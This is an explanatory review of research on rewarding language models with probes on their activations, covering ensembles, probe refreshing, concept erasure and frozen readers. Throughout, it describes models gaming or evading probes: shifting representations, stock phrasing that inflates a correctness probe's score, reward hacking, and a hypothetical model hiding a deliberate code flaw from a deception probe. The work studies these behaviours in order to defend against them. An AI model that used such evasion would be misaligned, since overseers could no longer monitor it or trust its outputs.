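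Probes trained on the same data may share errors for several reasons. If the person or model that labelled the examples mistook confident claims for true ones, every probe learns to reward confidence. If the examples contain no false encyclopedia articles, none of the probes has been trained on how to score one. The probes also read the same underlying model, so when it represents a false claim as true, even probes with quite different weights can all score the claim as true.

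Even separately trained language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that the overlap is greater between accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

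Some of that correlation may come from the benchmark, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But a separate test of choosing the better of two answers gave a similar figure of 2.0. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

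### The record of reward-model ensembles

Most experimental evidence on ensembles comes from reward models, whose activations for a given text stay fixed while the language model trains. These experiments therefore test whether ensembles resist gaming through the text, but not whether they resist shifts in the trained model's representations. They usually measure *overoptimization*, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

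**Different random seeds.** Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on preference labels from a much larger one, which had 7 billion parameters and served as the standard of true quality. In some runs, they made the labels noisy by reversing a quarter of them. The five models shared the same data but had different random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and the highest-scoring one was kept. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization in this test, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

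Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Both conservative rules reduced it over 3,000 training steps, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when training on the mean, but only about 20% when training with the disagreement penalty. Training on the mean had evidently found answers that some members scored too highly. The benefit of adding members leveled off at four or five.

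**Different pretraining.** Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times. This produced 25 reward models for each task and size, with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data. Their scores differed much more on texts that a model had optimized for one of them, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

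Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, the reward was used to select the best of many candidate summaries. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time when the selection used a single reward model, 87.3% when it used five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% when it used five that also differed in pretraining. The rule for combining members' scores mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

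Some faults remained even with the more diverse ensembles. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy left numbers out of their summaries. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these faults. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but poorly far from their training data, where all the members can wrongly extend the same pattern.

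These results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues because of the labels. Reversing labels at random adds noise but teaches no consistent wrong preference. When labelers slightly favor longer summaries, however, every reward model trained on their labels learns to favor length.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, producing a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. A language model trained on this reward beat one trained on an ordinary reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. In the paper's main plot, averaging up to ten models delayed the drop in quality but did not prevent it.

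One argument for averaging models' weights instead of their scores is that averaging weights keeps what the models have in common and discards wrong labels that individual models memorized, whereas averaging scores preserves those errors. Linear probes on the same activations don't gain this advantage, because averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their scores.

The closest counterpart to a probe ensemble is in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which put three linear outputs on one shared reward model. In reinforcement learning, this performed about as well as three separate reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites another comparison in which linear outputs resisted reward hacking less than ensemble members that each fine-tuned the network through small added matrices.

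Later work largely confirms that ensembles help partially. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five judges on school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges chose one. All five together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and they overstated quality by less. No other way of combining the judges' scores clearly beat averaging them. With averaging, the judges chose a correct answer for only 10% of the 120 test problems, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37%. The language model solved just 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so the test does not show how ensembles would perform with a more capable model.

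### Variety or number

By the variance formula, making probes less correlated can reduce variance more than adding probes. Four probes whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 reach a variance of 0.44s, which is lower than any number of probes can reach at a correlation of 0.5. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues also support using varied members, since their two kinds of ensemble had five members each and differed only in how much the members varied. But Kohli's judges came from seven model families and still shared most of their errors, so members that seem different may still make too many of the same errors.

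The source of the labels is probably the most important thing to vary between probes, because training them on separate examples does not correct a labelling mistake shared by all the examples. Wehner and Fritz trained all their probes on one classifier's labels and did not report how often the probes misjudged the same answers. Compared with one probe, ten probes were associated with better held-out readings in preference training, but not with lower toxicity in either kind of training.

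Reading several layers might help against representation shift, since the model would have to change its activations suitably at each one, unless an early shift carried forward to the rest. The toxicity experiments do not test this, because all their probes read the same layer. Using several layers offers less protection against text-level gaming, because the model may represent the false claim as true in all of them.

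Some direct evidence suggests that the type of probe matters. According to Wehner and Fritz, a 2025 stress test by Gupta and Jenner found that standard linear probes were vulnerable, while probes that select or weight individual tokens held up better.

Using varied probes in the reward also makes auditing harder, since the probes that add most to an ensemble are also the most useful ones to hold out. A check that resembles the reward can miss reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues detected less of it with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles than with a separate language model that had never seen those preferences.

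## Retraining the probe as the model changes

An ensemble of fixed probes doesn't adapt as the model changes, so training can keep producing activations that all of the probes misread. A developer can respond by retraining the probes, but researchers use "retraining" for two practices. The first is to train a fresh probe once, after the model has finished training, to check the result, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxicity. That probe never contributes to the reward, so it doesn't influence the model's training. The second, often called refreshing, is to retrain the reward probe repeatedly during training, so that each new version sets the reward for the next stretch of updates.

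### The refreshing loop

1. The current model writes a batch of texts.
2. A source outside the model, such as a person, a stronger model or a program that checks answers, labels each text as good or bad.
3. The developer runs the labelled texts through the current model and fits the probe to the activations.
4. The model trains for some number of steps on the reward from that probe.
5. The developer returns to step 1 with the changed model.

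In the two-number example, the representation shift left false text at (2, 3) and honest text at (2, 1), so the old probe scores them equally. A retrained probe has to use the second number. For example, it could subtract that number from 2, which scores honest text 1 and false text −1. Honest text then earns more reward again, so the model benefits from the shift only until the probe is retrained. The training labels must come from outside the model because the old probe would label the shifted false text as honest, and a new probe trained on those labels would repeat the error.

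The loop can also correct text-level gaming. The encyclopedia-style text has activation (3, 3), and once the outside source labels some of it false, the refitted probe gives it −1 as well.

A developer can avoid collecting new labels by running a stored set of labelled texts through the current model at each refit. This corrects for representation shift, because the probe is refitted on the model's new activations, but not for text-level gaming, because the stored texts don't include a style the model has only just begun to use. Labelling new texts corrects for both, but 1,500 labels at each of 50 refits add up to 75,000. If each label requires a stronger model with web search, the cost of labelling cancels much of the money the probe was supposed to save.

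Nanda expects regular retraining to be awkward in the training systems of leading AI companies, because it adds an unusual operation in the middle of a delicate process. Another participant in the discussion of his post estimated that it would take a few days' work.

If retraining the probe works, the model writes fewer bad texts to refit it on. Collecting 750 bad texts takes 7,500 samples when one in ten is bad and 75,000 when one in a hundred is. Suppose each activation vector has 4,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the average good and bad activations lie 3 units apart. With n bad examples and plenty of good ones, the estimated difference between the averages contains noise of length √(4,000/n). For 750 bad examples, the noise is 2.3 units long and the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.8 with the true one. For 20, the noise is 14 units long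 and the cosine drops to 0.2, so the reward would follow a mostly random direction. Reusing stored bad texts prevents this, though they become less like what the model now writes.

The probe goes stale between refits because it stays fixed while the model trains against it. If each training step moves false text 0.05 units along the probe's direction, the 3-unit gap between false and true text closes after 60 steps. Refitting every 20 steps limits the narrowing to 1 unit between refits.

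Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, measured the effect of this interval in an image classifier trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, the background always matched the bird. The researchers penalized the classifier for depending on the direction that represented the background, and periodically recomputed that direction. When they recomputed it every 50 steps, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. When they recomputed it every 500 or 5,000 steps, the dependence on the background could grow back between updates.

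A good retraining interval is hard to choose because the speed of re-encoding can vary. In their analysis of a simple linear network, the network re-encodes the concept at a rate proportional to how much its remaining errors correlate with the concept. Moving the penalty to the new direction removes useful information again, which raises that correlation and starts another round of re-encoding. A higher learning rate also speeds up re-encoding, so an interval that works in one run may be too long in another.

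### The dispute over refreshing

Retraining is meant to let the probe keep reading a concept whose representation in the model has moved but not disappeared. One commenter on Nanda's post argues that constant retraining even makes it safe to let gradients flow through the probe, because the probe would follow any shift those gradients cause.

Nanda worries more about probes that are retrained during training than about fixed ones. He thinks retraining a probe every 100 steps, for example, would probably make the training method more effective, but also seems likely to produce models whose representations are hard to probe. After training against a fixed probe, he expects a developer could probably still fit another one.

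The two-number example shows how this could happen. With a fixed probe, the second number stays unchanged, so a fresh probe can use it. Retraining the probe puts the second number into the reward, so training the model can then add (0, −2) to the activations for false text and make them identical to those for honest text. A real model has thousands of directions, so removing a concept this way would take many more rounds.

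The commenter replies that adding a probe to the loss has three possible outcomes:

- the representations do not shift, and the behavior improves
- the representations shift, but a refreshed probe can still read the concept
- the representations shift and refreshing no longer helps, for instance because the concept is now encoded nonlinearly and the probe is linear

The commenter thinks Nanda accepts this gamble for the first probe but refuses it after the second outcome has occurred, without explaining why the third should have become more likely. A model that has shifted its representations once may well do it again, but if the concept was still linearly readable after the first shift, it probably will be after the next one too.

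Nanda replies that he is concerned about repeatedly refreshing the probe and continuing to train. This puts much more optimization pressure on "the property of being probeable", and he expects the developer to eventually lose the ability to probe the model.

Both can be right, because the commenter is talking about a single round and Nanda about a whole run. If each round had an independent 2% chance of making the concept unreadable, the chance of this happening within 50 rounds would be 64%. But the rounds are not really independent. If some concepts always shift in ways a linear probe can follow, a concept that survives many rounds is more likely to be one of them. The disagreement is therefore about how the risk changes over many rounds, which experiments can measure.

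### Evidence from concept erasure

Fairness researchers have long used a similar loop to make a concept unreadable from a model's activations. In adversarial training, an encoder turns a text x into an activation h(x), and a classifier called the adversary learns to predict a protected attribute z, such as the writer's gender, from h(x). The adversary minimizes its prediction error L(adv(h(x)), z), while the encoder minimizes its main-task error minus the adversary's error. The adversary is in effect a probe that keeps updating throughout training.

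Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much demographic information adversarial training removes. They trained a small recurrent network to encode tweets and predict either their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that guessing an attribute would be right half the time. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% in every setting. They then trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets, to predict the attribute from the finished encoder's output.

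| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The loop made every attribute harder to read, as Nanda predicts, but did not fully remove them, even though removal was the goal. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries helped somewhat, and periodically restarting the adversary from random weights did no better. The results also show that the probe inside the loop is a poor guide to what remains readable. A developer who retrains a reward probe and sees its accuracy drop to chance cannot conclude that the concept is gone, and has to train a new probe from scratch to find out.

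Later methods remove the linear signal directly instead of training two networks against each other. INLP (2020) repeatedly fits a linear classifier and projects out the direction it uses. LEACE (2023) changes the activations so that both classes have the same average, which prevents a linear probe from separating them. Fel and colleagues applied both methods at the ninth layer of the bird classifier while the whole network kept training. After LEACE, a refitted linear probe predicted the background with an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still exceeded 0.98. The activations for the two backgrounds now had the same average but varied around it differently. Within two layers, the network had converted this difference back into a form that linear probes could read.

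Fel and colleagues tested repeated refitting on a small network they built. It could solve its task with 80.6% accuracy using an unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. They projected out the feature's linear direction and refitted the projection every K steps.

| | K of 20 or more | K of 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the feature that a linear probe explained | 90–93% | at most 1.4% |
| Accuracy right after a new erasure | about 50% | 80% |

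When refits were infrequent, the network rebuilt a linear code between them, and each new erasure disrupted it. When refits were frequent, the network kept using the feature through a nonlinear code, which a nonlinear probe read almost perfectly. This is the commenter's third outcome. A weak form of the nonlinear code already existed after the first erasure, and the refits strengthened it and trained the next layer to use it. This was a single run of a toy network, but it answers the commenter's question of why the third outcome should become more likely. Repeatedly erasing the linear code gives the nonlinear code, which forms more slowly, time to develop.

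A concept can also disappear altogether. Fel and colleagues applied their penalty at the last layer of the bird classifier and refreshed its direction every 100 steps. One version of the penalty included the strength of the background signal, so the network could lower the penalty by weakening that signal. Land and water backgrounds merged, and even a refitted nonlinear probe could not tell them apart. Another version, also refreshed, penalized only how sensitive the classifier's answer was to the background signal, and the backgrounds stayed readable.

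In erasure, the texts and their labels are fixed, because a tweet's author stays the same whatever the encoder computes. The encoder can defeat the adversary only by changing its representation, and training pushes it to do so as long as the adversary can recover any information about the labels. A language model trained on a self-read reward can also write different text, which then gets different labels. Once it writes only honest text, it gains nothing from shifting the activations of false text.

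This difference shrinks if another part of the reward favors the bad behavior. If a model earns reward for passing tests, even by cheating, training keeps favoring cheating that the probe misses, much as the toy network's training kept favoring the unwanted feature. Erasure is a better guide to that kind of training than to training in which honest text earns just as much reward.

### Refreshed probes in language models

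*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained two open models that readily answer harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. At each of up to 50 steps, the model wrote answers, and training pushed the activations on those answers toward the harmless side of a probe by backpropagating through the probe. A KL penalty limited changes on ordinary requests. The researchers either kept the probe fixed, updated it after each step from its previous weights, or refitted it from scratch after each step. The refits reused 1,500 stored answers with their original labels.

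The table shows their results for a single linear probe. An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 on 40 requests that were not used to choose the checkpoint. The AUC is for a fresh linear probe at its best layer.

| Reward probe | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: fresh-probe AUC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: fresh-probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
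| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Updated each step | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The model quickly evaded the fixed probe. The activations of harmful and harmless answers moved together toward the harmless side, so the training loss fell to zero even though the two remained separable. Refitting the probe cancels such a uniform shift because the threshold moves with the activations. The refitted probes' weight vectors rotated by up to about 90° during training.

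The table does not support Nanda's prediction about readability, since fresh probes worked as well after training against a refreshed probe as after training against a fixed one. But 50 steps is a short run, and taking the best layer can hide damage in other layers. Libon and colleagues found that some later layers did become harder to read in the runs that refitted the probe from scratch.

Training with continuously updated probes improved the models' behavior, but outright refusals made up at most 1% of their answers. Many answers reinterpreted the request as something harmless, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken text. A harmfulness probe rewards anything that does not register as harmful, and updating the probe doesn't change that. The improvement was also not durable. When Libon and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model trained against an updated group of nonlinear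 probes on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama, with its ordinary safety training, stayed at 0.12.

They also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against refreshed dishonesty probes for 30 steps. Its honesty, measured by whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them. Fresh probes kept an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. But they used the same 100 prompts to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score. With a standard error of about 0.05, choosing the best of 30 checkpoints could account for up to 0.1 of the gain, which is most of the improvement for the single probe but well under half of it for the group.

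Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness training and tested the probe they had fitted beforehand. Within 50 updates, its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the reward probe was fixed or refitted, while new linear probes reached 0.84 to 0.86. These results do not fully support the commenter's claim about gradients. Refitting kept the reward informative, but the gradients still made the original probe much less accurate, so a developer could not have relied on held-out probes fitted before training.

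Refreshing the probe has also worked in reinforcement learning, where its score is used as a plain number. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues used the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe answers as the reward direction, and recomputed it after each update. Mistral's harmfulness on held-out requests fell from 0.73 to 0.01, while the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. The model also became more cautious, answering 80% of harmless questions that sound alarming, down from 98%.

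All these language-model experiments refitted their probes on stored texts, so they tested whether retraining can keep up with changing representations, but not whether it can correct text-level gaming. In robotics, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) periodically updates a model that predicts a robot's chance of success, using new attempts by the robot being trained, so that the reward accounts for new behavior. Because this reward model is separate from the robot's policy, the work does not show whether a policy's own activations stay readable.

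Fel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference data for 975 steps while penalizing sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user wrongly disputes its answer. They recomputed the sycophancy direction every 10 steps, or nearly 100 times, which was more often than in the 50-step harmfulness runs. The original direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a freshly trained linear probe separated the classes perfectly throughout. Refitting at that pace had produced a nonlinear code in the toy network, but the penalty here was gentler. It discouraged the model from basing its preferences on sycophancy but did not remove the concept from the activations.

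The longest test of training that does push activations across a probe's boundary extended the harmfulness training on Mistral to 400 updates. By the end, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Fresh linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, and nonlinear ones added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a control run without the harmfulness penalty. Fel and colleagues found no sign of the nonlinear code that frequent refits had produced in their toy network. But the activations grew longer during training, and the software excluded any token whose activation exceeded twice the typical length. As more tokens passed that limit, the pressure from the probe weakened, so the run was a weaker test of readability than 400 full updates would have been.

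## Reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model

Instead of retraining a probe to keep up with changes in the model's activations, a developer can apply the probe to an unchanging copy of the starting model. The model being trained writes a text, the software runs the finished text through this *frozen reader*, and the probe scores the reader's activations. Training updates only the model that wrote the text, so the reader's activations for a given text never change.

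A language model's activations depend on its weights and the text so far, not on which model wrote the text. At the first training step, the frozen copy has the same weights as the model being trained, so it computes the same activations when reading the text as the trained model did when writing it. The activations diverge as training changes the trained model's weights, but the reward is read only from the frozen copy.

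Using a frozen copy requires memory for a second model and one more pass over each text. Processing a finished text is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

### Why representation shift earns nothing

For a linear probe the reward is R(x) = w·h₀(x) + b, where h₀(x) is the frozen reader's activation on text x. The trained model's weights appear nowhere in this expression, so ∇R(x) is exactly zero for every text. Of the two terms in the gradient of the expected reward, only the writing term remains:

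∇J = E[R(x) ∇log p(x)].

In the two-number example, where q is the share of honest texts and d is the shift in the activation of false text, a live reader gave J = 2q + (1 − q)(−1 + d). A frozen reader scores false text −1 regardless of d, so J = 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. Shifting the activations no longer changes J, and the incentive to write honestly is 3 instead of 3 − d.

The trained model's activations can still shift as a side effect, because the same weights produce both its text and its activations. But training doesn't reward shifts that would fool the probe. A given text also gets the same score throughout training, so a developer can store scores and compare texts from different stages on one scale.

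### Training Gemma to retract and correct its claims

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published the fullest test of a frozen reader in February 2026. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model states as fact) in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 requests for detailed answers in fields such as medicine, law and history.

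The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracted nearly 5 million checkable claims from the starting model's answers and checked them by web search. Gemini found support for 65% of the claims and none for 23%, and left the rest undecided. The starting model then tried to deal with each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded its attempts. Only 15% of the attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

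These labels trained four probes on the starting model's activations:

- a localization probe, which finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim
- a classification probe, which estimates the chance that such a claim is false
- a retraction probe, which estimates whether a retraction withdraws the specific error
- a correction probe, which estimates whether a correction replaces the error with something accurate

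The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other probes learn how much weight to give each token before they classify, so none of them is a plain linear probe.

At each step Gemma wrote answers, and the first two probes flagged claims with at least a 70% estimated chance of being false. In a separate context, Gemma then made 32 attempts at each flagged claim, and in each attempt could maintain, retract or correct it. The paper describes the reward for an attempt as the product of its legibility, its substance (whether it stays on topic) and its score from the retraction or correction probe. The frozen copy also judged legibility and substance, but by writing answers instead of through a probe.

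An illegible attempt earned −0.2, and one that was vague or maintained the claim earned 0. Other corrections earned between 0.1 and 0.95, depending on the probe. Because retractions are easier than corrections, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for retractions at about two-thirds of that range. They also adjusted a further penalty during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

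Before training, Gemma properly resolved 17% of the false claims that the monitor caught. By step 60 it resolved 53%, almost entirely by retracting them. When training ended at step 360, it resolved 52%, but nearly a third of those successes were now corrections.

Training also included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02. Every 192 steps, Prasad and colleagues replaced the reference model for this penalty with the current model. The penalty therefore limited how fast Gemma changed, but not how far it could move from the frozen reader over the whole run.

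### What the 58% reduction consists of

The headline result, a 58% cut in hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts, is for the trained model combined with the monitoring probes and best-of-32 sampling, not for the trained model alone. For each flagged claim, the system generated 32 attempts, identified the most common action among them and kept the highest-scoring attempt that used it. It inserted that attempt into the answer, and the model continued writing from there.

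The paper's results, averaged over three random seeds, give these counts:

| | False claims per answer | Reduction added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without inserted text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with attempts inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 35 points come from how the inserted text affects the text that follows. Correcting an error early can prevent later claims that build on it, and may also make the model more cautious in general. The last 13 points come from the false claims that the attempts resolved, minus the true claims they spoiled.

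Much of the reduction in false claims doesn't depend on training against the frozen reader. When the untrained Gemma used the same monitor and inserted a single attempt for each flagged claim, false claims fell by 31%. The trained model reached 57% in the same setup, so training accounts for about 25 points and best-of-32 sampling for only one or two. Only the 10-point drop in ordinary answers needs no probes at run time. That drop seems to carry over from training on retractions and corrections, since the reward applied only to those.

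Two comparisons suggest that the probe reward itself was useful. Supervised fine-tuning on the attempts that Gemini had labelled for the reward probes cut false claims by 39% with the monitor and inserted text, but did not reduce them in ordinary answers. Prasad and colleagues evaluated only one seed of this fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the project, they rewarded Gemma according to its own written grades, and it hallucinated more.

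They also checked whether the model had lowered its error count through shortcuts such as making fewer claims. Its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, against 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The probe reward cost roughly $3,800 for the first 300 steps, about 90 times less than the estimated $344,000 for Gemini. The probe figure covers 12.4 hours on 128 graphics processors, and the Gemini figure covers only search fees at $35 per thousand attempts. Neither includes the labels for the probes. Producing those labels by checking each claim twice in batches of ten and grading some 660,000 attempts would have cost about $58,000 at the same price per search. Adding this to the cost of the probe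 reward gives a total under a fifth of the Gemini estimate, and a developer can reuse the labels in later runs with the same frozen reader.

### Whether the probes still worked on the trained model

At run time, the monitoring probes read the trained model's own activations, so they can check claims while the model is still writing. On ordinary answers, 88% of the claims they flagged were false (their precision), and they caught 61% of all false claims (their recall). With attempts inserted into the answers, precision was 85% and recall 56%. The paper's counts imply a recall of 62% for the starting model in both settings. Training therefore hardly changed recall on ordinary answers but lowered it somewhat on answers with insertions. The inserted text may have removed the false claims that were easiest to catch, or made the rest of the answer less like the probes' training text.

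Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes more directly. They had the trained model write 32 attempts for each flagged claim and chose among them twice, once by running the probes on the frozen copy's activations and once by running the same probes on the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same, with the chosen attempts correcting 22% to 24% of the caught false claims and properly retracting 32% to 34%. The paper's text says the comparison used one seed, but its results table lists three, and no rate differs by more than about 0.6 points.

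This shows that 360 steps of training barely changed how the probes ranked attempts. It doesn't show that the ranking would hold if training rewarded changing it. The reward was read from a frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations, however easy, would not by itself have raised the reward. The experiment therefore can't establish the conclusion Prasad and colleagues draw in Goodfire's announcement, that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations." Like AUC, the test would also miss a shift that raised all the scores equally.

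The paper itself is more careful, saying that in this case the model learned the behavior more easily than it learned to evade the probe. It adds that further optimization could plausibly change this and that the question needs more work. The announcement calls the result "only a first data point". Rosa Del Mar's *Probe Based Hallucination Reduction And Monitorability Constraints* (2026), a short secondhand summary, says Goodfire observed that when it pushed training harder, the model became incoherent before it showed signs of subverting the probe. The summary gives no figures and doesn't say whether the incoherent text scored well, which would itself be a form of text-level gaming.

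Repeating the experiment on other models would help to settle how general the result is. Goodfire now offers Silico, a platform that its *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as including an agent that plans and runs experiments. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, customers can use Silico to replicate research on their own models and data. Neither source reports results from repeating the hallucination experiment.

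### Text that a fixed reader misjudges

A frozen reader's scoring rule never changes, so text-level gaming has a fixed target. In the two-number example, the reader scores honest text 2, plain false text −1 and encyclopedia-style false text 3. Suppose the starting model writes these kinds of text 50%, 49% and 1% of the time. The table shows the best policy for different KL penalty weights β.

| | Honest | Plain false | Encyclopedia-style false | Average score |
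|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.5 |
| β = 1 | 91% | 4% | 5% | 1.9 |
| β = 0.5 | 87% | under 1% | 13% | 2.1 |
| β = 0.2 | 25% | under 1% | 75% | 2.7 |
| β = 0.1 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | 3.0 |

Light optimization makes the model much more honest, because the probe recognizes most false text. As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising while honest text almost disappears. A developer who stopped at β = 1 would correctly report a success, but could not predict from that result what happens at β = 0.2.

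Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) observed this kind of collapse in a Stanford course report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on puzzles in which it must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.98. When the probe's estimate became the only reward, it stayed close to the true score for about 30 steps. Within 100 steps it had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, but the accuracy of the model's first answers fell from 55% to 24%.

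A second run started from a model with no prior reinforcement learning, and its accuracy fell from 29% to 7%. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing in its reasoning, such as "step by step" and assurances that an answer had been verified. All of its texts contained at least three kinds, compared with 15% of the texts from a model trained on correct answers. The probe's training data came from the texts of the model trained on correct answers, where stock phrasing had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. In the texts of the model trained on the probe's score, the correlation was 0.03.

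The probe in these runs read a separate copy of the model, but Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the copy with the latest checkpoint every round, so shifting activations may have contributed to the high scores. A fixed copy would probably still have rewarded the stock phrases, because they are in the text itself.

Several differences could explain why Gemma did better. Its correction probe was trained on hundreds of thousands of attempts, most of them failures that the same model wrote in response to the same instructions, so the probe couldn't predict success well from a confident tone alone. Prasad and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower and a KL penalty twenty times larger. The models and tasks differ as well, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered most.

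The other factors in Gemma's reward, judgments of legibility and substance, can block gibberish and vague retractions, but they don't check whether a claim is true. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a stronger second factor, a program that checked the equation. When they multiplied the probe's score by the program's, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, and the collapse did not occur. But a developer who has such a program has much less need for a probe.

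Before training, Gemma maintained 29% to 43% of the true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. Afterwards it maintained practically none of them, and "corrected" or retracted them instead. The frozen reader could not prevent this small failure. Maintaining a claim never earned any reward, and the reward probes were trained only on attempts to deal with false claims, so they had no examples of true claims that should be left alone. The failure affected about one claim per answer, and the 58% figure is net of this damage. A live reader trained on the same labels would have had the same gap.

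### Text unlike the probe's training data

Even if the trained model doesn't learn to game the probe, its writing can drift away from the texts the developer used to fit the probe. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success only for texts similar to those examples. Gemma stayed close to its starting point, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 per token, so the probe mostly scored familiar kinds of text. In a longer run, or one that teaches a new style or skill, the probe would have to score less familiar text.

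Prasad and colleagues saw unfamiliar text derail about 3% of answers when they inserted attempts into them. In one answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the trained model first corrected a detail, then wrongly wrote that it knew of no such case, and then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

One proposal is to send claims to a more expensive checker whenever the probe is unsure. That would help with ordinary hard cases, but not with texts the probe confidently misjudges, which training makes more common. A developer could instead periodically label a random sample of new texts and refit the probe on the frozen copy. Older labelled examples would remain fully usable because the copy's activations for them never change.

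### What the trained model represents but does not write

The frozen reader receives only the text, so it can't use anything the trained model has learned to compute but doesn't express. If training teaches the model a fact the starting model didn't know, the trained model may state it correctly and still lose reward, because the frozen reader's activations indicate doubt. This limit mattered less for Gemma, because the aim was to make better use of information the starting model already had.

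Concealment is a harder problem. Suppose a model learns during training to leave a subtle flaw in a computer program, and its activations represent the flaw as deliberate. The frozen copy never learned to do this, so when it processes the same program, its activations may represent the flaw as an accident or not at all. A deception probe on the frozen copy would then have nothing to detect, though a probe on the trained model's own activations might detect the intention.

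The developer can still run a probe on the trained model's activations as a test. The reward never depended on those activations, so training has not directly pushed them toward producing false readings. Reading the reward from a frozen copy therefore fits well with the policy of keeping live readings for audits. However, the audit is only partly independent if its probe and the reward probe learned from the same labels.

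### Whether the reward is still self-read

A reward read from a frozen copy of the trained model counts as self-read under the definition used here, but the copy works much like an ordinary reward model because it is a separate network with fixed weights that assigns a number to a text. Prasad and colleagues note that the reader could even be a different model from the one in training. The experiments on overoptimization of reward models are therefore direct evidence that freezing the reader does not prevent text-level gaming.

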